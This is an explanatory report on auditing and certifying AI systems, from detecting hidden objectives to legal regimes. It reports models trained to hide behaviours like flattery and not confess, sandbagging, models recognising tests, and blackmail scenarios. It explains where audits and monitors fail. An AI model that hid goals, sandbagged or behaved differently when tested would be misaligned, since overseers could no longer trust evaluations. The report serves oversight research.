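Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. They trained a model to pursue such an objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth was the only team limited to black-box access, but it also lacked the training data that the others had, so the result doesn't show which limitation caused it to fail.

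People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

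| Tools given to the agent | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat and the best prompting tool, in which a second model writes varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Giving auditing agents more access to the model did not reliably improve their results. The honesty tool made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. Agents also neglected useful tools. When they had a tool for making the model continue a piece of raw text, they never used it in two thirds of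 runs.

How the behaviour was planted affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor therefore can't quote a single detection probability for its method, because the probability also depends on the model, and nobody knows which of these types a model with a real hidden aim would resemble.

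These rates limit how much reassurance a clean result can give. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit has a 22% chance of detecting such an aim, a clean result lowers the 10% only to 8%. An audit with a 58% chance of detection lowers it to about 4.5%, and lowering it to 1% requires a detection probability of about 90%.

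Repeating the audit helps less than it might seem to, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. Five runs would succeed at least once 71% of the time if every run had an independent 22% chance of success, but the chance depends on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one type of model it noticed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. A different tool found the bias in 14 of 16. An auditor whose first attempt finds nothing should usually change tools before trying again.

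Real auditors might do better or worse than this agent. It ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had little time, so a stronger agent or a team of people would probably find more. But it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. A certification scheme could still require auditors to try their methods on planted behaviours first, because an auditor who finds no hidden aim in a new model offers little reassurance if they have never found one in a model known to have one.

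### Making test results more trustworthy

A private test set stops the developer from tuning the system to particular questions, but a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen. Tests built from real conversations are harder to recognise. Researchers can take a conversation from the logs, delete the last reply and have the model write a new one. The rest of the conversation still contains traces of the model that originally took part, and Li and colleagues found that these traces remained detectable even after they replaced the last nine messages. The method is also poorly suited to failures that develop over a long exchange.

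An auditor can also compare test results with logs of real use. Suppose people recheck 3,000 test refunds and 3,000 real ones, and find 2 improper refunds in the test and 9 in the logs. If the agent were equally careful in both, at least 9 of the 11 improper refunds would come from the logs only about 3% of the time. The auditor should then doubt the test, though the cause might be unrealistic test cases rather than the agent recognising the test. Logs can't show how the agent would respond to an attack that no customer has tried, and the auditor has to make sure that the retailer hasn't removed embarrassing cases.

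Testing a version without safeguards helps when a model openly refuses dangerous requests. It is less reliable against sandbagging, because a model can stop refusing and still give deliberately poor answers. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, models trained not to refuse still hid their abilities.

Examining a model's internals can reveal that it recognises a test even when its text doesn't show it. Researchers can also suppress the signs of recognition and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that the model then mentioned being tested less often. A model that says less about a test may still recognise it, so the auditor has to check its behaviour too. Outside auditors rarely have the access to run these checks themselves and usually depend on the developer's measurements.

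Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness alongside every safety result. If a model often recognises a test and the auditor has no evidence from real use to compare it with, the result should count as inconclusive. Anthropic took roughly this view in October 2025, when it tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would resort to blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic said it was withholding the full results because it didn't trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

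## How can an auditor know that the certified system is the one in use?

Every finding about the refund agent applies only to the version the auditor tested. A dishonest company might swap in another version after the audit, but honest retailers also change their agents many times a year, and a supplier can change its model without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that regulators check a service for compliance at the start and then assume it keeps serving the same model, although outsiders rarely monitor it for changes.

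### What has to be identified

An agent's behaviour depends on much more than its model. Each row below describes a change to one part of the refund agent, with the rest kept the same.

| Part | Example of a change | Finding that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The supplier trains the model further but keeps its product name | Any result from behavioural testing |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Before Christmas, a manager adds "keep customers happy" | Few improper refunds |
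| Filters | An engineer loosens a filter that was blocking genuine complaints | Resistance to manipulation |
| Tools | The refund tool starts to accept a card other than the one the customer paid with | Resistance to manipulation |
| Data sources | The agent can now read the orders of everyone at the same address | Protection of personal data |
| Routing | At busy times, some conversations go to a smaller, cheaper model | Handover to a human |

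Only the supplier's extra training alters the audited model. An auditor who checked nothing but its weights would miss the other five changes.

A filter can change a system's behaviour without anyone noticing. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable, which described a classifier used to detect when people were using the model to develop frontier language models. If the classifier detected such use, the system would silently perform worse. An auditor who tested only refund conversations would probably never trigger the classifier.

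Technical changes can also make the system in use behave differently from the certified one. A provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds that a different chip or compiler can affect a model's outputs, and so can a routing error that sends requests to a misconfigured server.

The retailer's order database changes with every sale, so a certificate can't specify its exact contents, but it can specify which records the agent may read and who may edit them.

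### Hashes and signed build records

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. During the audit, the auditor records the hashes of the prompt, filters and tool settings. If the files in use later have the same hashes, they are identical to the audited files. The comparison takes seconds and costs almost nothing.

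A signed build record also shows where a program came from. The system that builds the program signs a statement listing the source code, the settings and the hash of the finished program. The auditor can then check that the program on the retailer's server came from the code the auditor read, provided nobody has tampered with the build system or stolen its signing key.

In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), a single hash covers a bundle of files, including the compiled model and its weights. Any change to the bundle invalidates all earlier proofs about it. Correcting a spelling mistake in the refund agent's prompt changes the hash, as does rewriting the refund policy, so someone still has to judge whether the change matters.

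Hashes also don't show which files are running. The retailer could keep the audited files in a folder and run something else, a problem Scaramuzza and colleagues call the "deployment integrity gap." They suggest signed logs of every file the service loads, or a chain of hashes covering every input and reply. But if the retailer signs the logs, the auditor still has to trust the retailer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same objection to signed receipts from AI providers. The retailer also can't hash its supplier's model, because it has only a version name.

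### Comparing outputs

An auditor without access to the model's files can send prompts to the public service and compare its replies with those of the audited model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. With about 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. The test doesn't show whether the differences did any harm.

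This method requires a trusted copy of the model, which the retailer's auditor doesn't have. The auditor can instead save replies during the audit and compare them with new ones later. *You've Changed* (2025) shows that this comparison can reveal a new model, a subtly altered prompt or a different mixture of models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that tracking output probabilities, if the supplier discloses them, can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning and costs much less than other methods.

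A comparison that finds no difference is weak evidence that nothing changed. If the provider routes 1% of conversations to a cheaper model, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 test conversations reaches it. An auditor who runs a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate can expect two or three false alarms a year, so the auditor should run further tests after an alarm before anyone suspends a certificate. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider that recognises test prompts can send them to the model it claims to serve, so test prompts should look ordinary.

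### Secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the server's operator can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware measures the software loaded at startup and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor compares the signed measurement with the one recorded during the audit.

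Attestation covers the software loaded at launch. If the refund agent fetches its prompt from a database every morning, a manager can edit the prompt and the attestation will stay the same. To prevent this, the retailer can have the attested software reject any prompt, filter or tool setting whose hash isn't on an approved list. Whoever controls the list then decides which prompts, filters and settings the agent can use. Anthropic's design for protecting its own models uses a keyserver to determine which environments to trust, and the company is exploring whether outside parties could validate the trusted code and run independent keyservers.

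The auditor also has to trust the chipmaker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long operations take. Attestation can't show that the software is good, and a correctly attested agent may still pay out improper refunds.

Secure hardware slows AI models only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a slowdown of about 1.5% for a model with 229 billion parameters on four chips, but poorly configured software was 30 to 40% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they didn't test whether the protection withstands attack. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found a slowdown of 4 to 8% on the older H100 chip.

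### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a computation met a stated condition without revealing the data behind it. An AI provider first publishes a commitment, which ties the provider to one set of weights while keeping them secret. For each reply, it can then prove that those weights produced that reply to that prompt. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a similar use in which a bank proves that its approved model calculated a credit score from approved data.

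The auditor no longer has to trust the provider's account of which model it ran, but does have to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it. The auditor must also check that the commitment is to the audited model, because a provider can produce valid proofs about a different model.

Until recently these proofs were far too slow for large language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a 7-billion-parameter model. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic introduced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and Solberg described Sable in *Sable* (2026). The table compares them with the earlier system zkLLM and with a method that takes less compute, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different machines and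 prove different things, so the times aren't directly comparable.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Measured time | Proof size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB | Approximates some steps of the model |
| Lightweight proofs | 7 billion | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the computation | About 3.4 MB | Opens only some of the computation, so the guarantee is weaker |
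| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 141 MB | Doesn't hide the weights |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | Checks only one token by default |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what ordinary serving software needs to read the same text, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times. With that overhead, no retailer would pay to prove every conversation. But Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proving a random sample of 3,000 such conversations would cost about $192. The provider has to commit to its replies before it learns which ones the auditor will sample, because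 otherwise it could run the audited model only for those.

FlashProve and Sable both prove results for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary decimal arithmetic on chips can give slightly different results from one run to the next. In one of Solberg's tests, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original model 86.3% of the time. So if the retailer wants to rely on these proofs, the auditor has to run the behavioural tests on the whole-number version, and the retailer has to serve that version to customers.

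Song proposes avoiding this problem by checking random pieces of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. The provider's commitment also covers hidden prompts, number formats and the rule for choosing each token. With 315 checks, a provider that faked half the work would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of escaping detection, even with 2^64 attempts. However, under these settings a provider can fake just under half the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 checks, and proving then requires about 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to produce one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

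Song's proofs don't show whether information from outside tools is true, and they don't cover separate models such as external classifiers. For the refund agent, a proof could confirm the model and prompt even if the order database contained a false delivery date.

Hashes and regular output comparisons are a sensible minimum for most certificates, with secure hardware added where a secret change could do serious harm. Proofs are currently more useful for spot checks and disputes. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, participants at a workshop run by the research group FAR.AI were more optimistic about proofs. They thought proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because auditors could then tell whether earlier test results still apply.

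### Three audit rhythms

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how fast each part of a company changes. Governance, safety culture and incident response change slowly, so they would get a deep review once or twice a year. A new release, a training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review. The fastest-changing parts, such as settings and the behaviour of the live service, would need automated monitoring that logs changes and raises an alert when the system departs from what the auditor certified.

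At the retailer, the auditor might examine the incident process every January and return if the agent gains a new tool or leaks someone's address. Software would compare the hashes of the live files with those of the certified files every few minutes.

Monitoring behaviour alone can be slow to reveal a change. Suppose staff recheck 100 refunds a week, and the share of improper refunds jumps from 0.04% to 1%. They have a 63% chance of finding at least one improper refund in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. If the share rises only to 0.3%, still three times the limit, it takes about ten weeks to reach a 95% chance, and a system within the limit could easily produce one improper refund among that many checks. If a manager's edit to the prompt caused the rise, the hash comparison would reveal the edit within minutes. But the comparison wouldn't detect a change in the supplier's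 model or a new trick by fraudsters, so the retailer needs both kinds of monitoring.

### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the conditions on which it rests, such as the model version and safety settings, and to define which changes require a new assessment. If a material change occurs, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed it. The refund agent's certificate might include these conditions:

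| Condition | How the certifier learns that it has failed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier serves the named model version | Notice from the supplier, or an output comparison confirmed by a second test | Suspension of findings based on behavioural tests until the auditor repeats them |
| The prompt, filters and tool settings match the recorded hashes | Automatic comparison | Regression tests if the change is within agreed limits, otherwise suspension |
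| Payment software blocks refunds above £200 | A daily attempt to refund £201 on a dummy order | Immediate suspension |
| Staff recheck 200 refunds a month | Monthly record sent to the certifier | A warning, then suspension after a second missed month |
| The agent serves only the British shop | Order logs | No cover for other shops until the auditor tests them |

A certificate also needs an expiry date, because some assumptions can fail without triggering an alert. For example, attack methods improve even if the retailer changes nothing. Suspension suits a problem the retailer may be able to fix, while withdrawal suits one it can't or won't.

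Customers and business partners need to know when a certificate is no longer valid, but a PDF certificate on the retailer's website would look the same after the certifier had suspended it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digitally signed certificate that software can read. It would contain the permitted use, any conditions, an expiry date, its revocation status and a hash of the audit evidence. A payment company could check it automatically before accepting the agent's refunds.

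The hardest part is deciding which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification, and they warn auditors against overreacting. If every spelling correction suspended the certificate, the retailer would stop making corrections or stop reporting them.

### Systems that change every week

Critics can fairly object that a new audit for every update would take too much time. Suppose a full audit of the refund agent takes 20 working days, and the retailer updates the agent every week. Auditing every version of this one chatbot would take 1,040 working days a year, the work of nearly five full-time auditors. Each audit would also finish about three weeks after the retailer had replaced the audited version.

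The retailer and certifier can avoid most of this work by agreeing in advance which changes are allowed. The retailer might be free to reword greetings, add products and update opening hours, as long as the agent passes an automated regression test, which checks that an update hasn't made it worse. The auditor would still have to review a new tool, a different model, a looser filter or a higher refund limit. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows something similar for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can get a plan for future changes authorised along with the device and then make those changes without a new application.

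One 20-day audit a year, four 5-day reviews of larger changes and half-day checks of the other 48 updates would reduce the total to 64 days. These figures are invented, but the saving would be large under most reasonable assumptions. Auditors of frontier developers could similarly review each major release in depth and leave most smaller updates to automated tests.

A regression test runs the certified version and the new one on the same cases. The auditor looks at the cases where only one version fails. For example, the new version might fail 12 cases that the certified version passed, and pass 3 that the certified version failed. If the update made no difference, the chance of a split at least that bad would be under 2%. The test set should include difficult cases and known attacks, because ordinary refunds produce too few failures to compare.

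The auditor has to compare each update with the certified version, not the previous one. Otherwise, if each update is allowed to add 0.01 percentage points to the rate of improper refunds, an agent that starts at 0.04% can reach 0.14% after ten updates, which is above the limit even though every update passed. The auditor also needs to keep the test cases private and replace some regularly.

Regression tests will still miss some harmful updates. If ten updates in a year make the agent worse, and the tests have a 90% chance of catching each one, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. The certifier therefore needs to monitor real refunds and be able to make the retailer restore an earlier version. The retailer may also be tempted to describe a major change as a minor one. To catch this, the auditor can randomly sample updates from the server's record and check how the retailer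 classified each one.

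## What do existing laws and certification schemes require?

No law in the table below requires the retailer to have its refund agent audited. Handling refunds isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the retailer doesn't train frontier models. It could apply for two of the certificates, but both are voluntary.

| Regime | Object audited | Who audits | Evidence required | Must the auditor test the system? | Interval | What is published |
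|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | A certification body | Policies, records, interviews | No | Yearly visits, full re-audit every three years | The certificate and its scope |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | An approved auditor, with independent testers | Policies, technical controls, test results | Yes | Tests every quarter, certificate renewed yearly | The requirements and the certificate |
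| EU AI Act, internal control | A high-risk system and its provider's quality management | The provider itself | Technical documentation, including the provider's tests | There is no outside auditor | Before sale and after a substantial change | An entry in an EU database, mostly public |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The same | An assessment body designated by a national authority | The same, plus datasets and further tests where needed | Only if the provider's tests don't satisfy it | Periodic audits; certificate lasts up to four or five years | The same |
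| New York City Local Law 144 | A tool for hiring or promotion | An independent auditor | Data on past applicants, or test data | It must calculate selection rates but needn't run the tool | Yearly | A summary of the results |
| Illinois SB 315 | A frontier developer's compliance with its safety framework and related duties | An independent third party | All materials "reasonably necessary" | No | Yearly from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report |
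| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditors themselves | A state agency | The applicant's qualifications and methods | No | No audit of AI is compulsory | The criteria for auditors |
| White House accord | A frontier developer's internal controls | An auditor or evaluator hired by the developer | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Two voluntary certificates

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It then compares its practices with the standard's list of 38 controls and justifies any it leaves out. One control concerns verification and validation, so if a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds, the auditor checks that the retailer has a method for testing the agent and uses it. The standard sets no maximum rate of improper refunds. A retailer that decided to tolerate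 a rate of 1 in 50 could be certified if it had assessed the risk, recorded the decision and followed its own procedures.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is a standard for certifiers. It adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for certifying management systems, including rules on what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit needs. These rules make it harder for a certifier to send an auditor who knows little about AI or to rush the audit, but they don't make the audit a test of the agent itself.

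AIUC-1 suits the refund agent better. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Testers try to manipulate the agent and to make it invent facts or misuse its tools, which is close to the retailer's second requirement. Desai welcomes AIUC-1's pairing with SOC 2 but adds that better methods can't make up for an assessor who lacks expertise or independence.

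The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for AI agents. An insurer that must pay for an agent's mistakes has good reason to want the agent tested honestly, but it also has reason to concentrate on the harms its policies cover. A customer who waits an hour for a human, for example, is harmed but may never make a claim.

Quarterly tests are frequent for certification, but about twelve of the retailer's weekly updates will reach customers between tests, so the certifier still needs hash comparisons and regression tests.

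### The two routes in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set before testing begins.

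EU legislators have postponed the start date of the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Most providers of listed systems will use the internal-control route. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. In ISO/IEC's terms this is a first-party assessment, meaning that no one outside the company has certified the system. National authorities can investigate later, but the CE mark on a CV-screening tool is not proof of an independent audit.

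The second route uses a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require one. Their providers may choose internal control if they have fully applied the EU's official technical standards for the Act's requirements. A provider must use a notified body if those standards don't exist yet or if it applied only some of them. AI in a medical device goes through the assessment that already applies to the device. Both routes adapt assessment modules that the EU has long used for other products.

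The notified body's powers increase in steps. Suppose a company sells a face-recognition system that spots banned supporters at football grounds and claims the system rarely mistakes one person for another.

1. The notified body reads the technical documentation. Where relevant, it also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary.
2. If the evidence is too thin, perhaps because the company tested only in daylight, the body can demand more evidence or more tests.
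3. If it isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. If every other reasonable way of checking has failed, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters.

The third step is unusual because it is an obligation. A notified body that distrusts the company's tests can't just note its doubts and issue the certificate. But the obligation applies only when the body is dissatisfied, so one that is busy or wants to keep a client can avoid the work by accepting the company's tests too readily.

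The fourth step allows white-box access only as a last resort, after other methods have proved insufficient. This protects trade secrets, but auditors often want white-box access to find faults that other methods gave no hint of, and in those cases they can't show that the other methods were insufficient.

The notified body also audits the provider's quality management periodically and may retest the system during these audits. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, its changes don't count as substantial when the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

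According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Vietnam requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes. These requirements are stricter than the EU's for most systems on its high-risk list.

### Local Law 144: what happened when employers could opt out

New York City has required AI audits since July 2023, so unlike newer regimes, it already has a record of how the requirement has worked in practice. Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

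The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, as a rule-of-thumb sign of possible discrimination, so 0.75 would raise concern. Local Law 144 requires the measurement but sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

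The measurement itself can be weak. Suppose the tool selects 8 of 20 men and 5 of 20 women, a ratio of 0.63. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about half the time. The city's rules don't require the auditor to report this uncertainty. They also let an employer use data pooled from several employers if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before, so a published ratio may mostly describe other companies' applicants.

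Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because some don't use such tools and others had decided that theirs fell outside the definition, since a recruiter makes the final choice. An outsider can't tell these employers from one that is ignoring the law, a problem Wright and colleagues named "null compliance".

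An employer has a reason not to publish, because a bad ratio on its website could help a rejected applicant sue. If it publishes nothing, it can be fined only if the city notices, and the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

The city rarely detected violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. Those who did call the city's helpline might not have reached the right office, since three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls were misrouted.

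The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They called these cases possible because, like the students, they had difficulty establishing who was covered. Even so, the difference suggests that the department wasn't looking closely.

Any scheme that lets companies decide whether they are covered is vulnerable to this problem. New York could have required each large employer to file a short statement of which hiring software it uses and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. Inspectors could then have checked a sample of those statements.

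### Illinois: an annual audit against the developer's own framework

Illinois avoids most of that uncertainty by covering very few companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026 as SB 315, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. California and New York also require frontier developers to publish frameworks, but neither requires an audit, according to the law firm Cooley.

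The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces such risks, secures unreleased weights, and handles danger from models used inside the company. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

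The auditor must have worked with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking copies or notes. Those limits protect secrets, but without notes, the auditor will struggle to compare records.

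The report states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. These provisions do not require the auditor to test a model. The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, so the auditor can check that the promised tests took place and that someone acted on the results. An auditor might argue that it needs access to a model to confirm a particular claim, but the Act neither grants nor rules out such access.

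The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to look for late reports unless the developer promised prompt reporting in its framework.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the developer may keep permitted redactions even when officials ask to see the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which only the Attorney General can seek. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual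 revenue.

### California: choosing the auditors first

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither makes audits compulsory. SB 813 sets up a way to recognise "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for these organisations by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is not controlled by those it assesses. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency will write procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work, have serious conflicts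 of interest or fail to keep adequate records.

This is close to accreditation. The state will identify the auditors it considers competent, but it won't endorse any AI system, and developers don't have to hire any of those auditors. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill once gave developers of certified systems a defence against injury claims, which legislators later softened into a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The signed law contains neither provision. It treats an audit performed to a recognised standard as relevant evidence in court, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore have less to gain from an audit, but injured customers don't have to overcome a certificate sold by a lenient auditor.

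*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a version of the bill that would have created a commission to write two sets of standards. A minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law. An advanced standard would have covered whether a system substantially exceeded the minimum and kept its risks at a level appropriate to its purpose. The legislature dropped the commission and both standards but kept the independent verification organisations, so California will recognise experts in assessing risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable.

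According to CalMatters, AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and from taking on audits where a business or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. It also protects auditors' employees who report wrongdoing. Auditors that break the rules can lose their place on the register and be referred to the Attorney General.

Setting criteria first, as California is doing, is sensible if compulsory audits follow, because Illinois has required an audit before anyone has decided who is competent to do it. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that more rules are likely and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". The first compulsory audits in Illinois and the deadline for California's criteria are both in 2028.

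### Following a framework and being safe

Illinois auditors will examine whether a developer followed its published commitments. A developer can pass this check even if its models are unsafe.

Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards once a model can help a novice complete 80% of the steps needed to make a dangerous pathogen. The developer runs the promised test on its new model, which reaches 70%. It records the result, has the right executive sign it and releases the model without the safeguards. An auditor would find full compliance, even though a biologist might say that 70% is already far too dangerous because the missing steps are easy to look up.

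The developer could also raise the threshold to 90% before the next release. Illinois would require it to publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The auditor would then check the next model against the weaker rule. The Act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which deters developers from inventing justifications but not from sincerely making bad judgements.

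The case for auditing developers' compliance with their own promises is mainly practical. An auditor can check a promise against the records and reach a conclusion that a second auditor would probably share, whereas there is no agreed standard for a safe frontier model. In 2024 Anthropic supported third-party testing but warned, in a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". A law that fixed safety standards too early might force developers to keep running tests that are no longer very informative. Compliance audits also give developers a reason to make their promises more specific, but also to make fewer of them.

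Anthropic has since changed its mind about the law. In June 2026 Dario Amodei argued in an essay that frontier models should be treated like aircraft. A qualified third party would test them for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government would block or reverse the release of models that failed. A proposal that Anthropic published with the essay would give evaluators access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluators would publish their own assessment of each risk and say where they disagreed with the developer.

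This addresses the 70% problem directly, since the evaluator isn't bound by the developer's threshold. But aircraft inspectors can draw on decades of accident investigations and calculate how much load a wing will bear. An evaluator judging whether a model might escape human control has much less to work from. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it also found the company's argument for that conclusion inadequate. Publishing both findings is useful, but a regulator who has to allow or block a release needs to know which one should determine the decision.

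Cooley expects even the Illinois audits to involve judgements about safety, because an auditor can't assess whether a safeguard is effective without some view of the danger. An auditor who finds that staff followed a framework exactly, but that the framework's threshold makes little sense, should report both. The Act's requirement to assess internal controls permits this but doesn't oblige auditors to do it.

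A legislature that isn't ready to define safety could still narrow the gap by specifying what the framework must at least include. It might require every developer to test for the same few dangerous abilities, publish the threshold for each and explain in advance why a model just below that threshold would be acceptable. Auditors would still check compliance, but a developer couldn't pass by promising very little.

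### The White House accord

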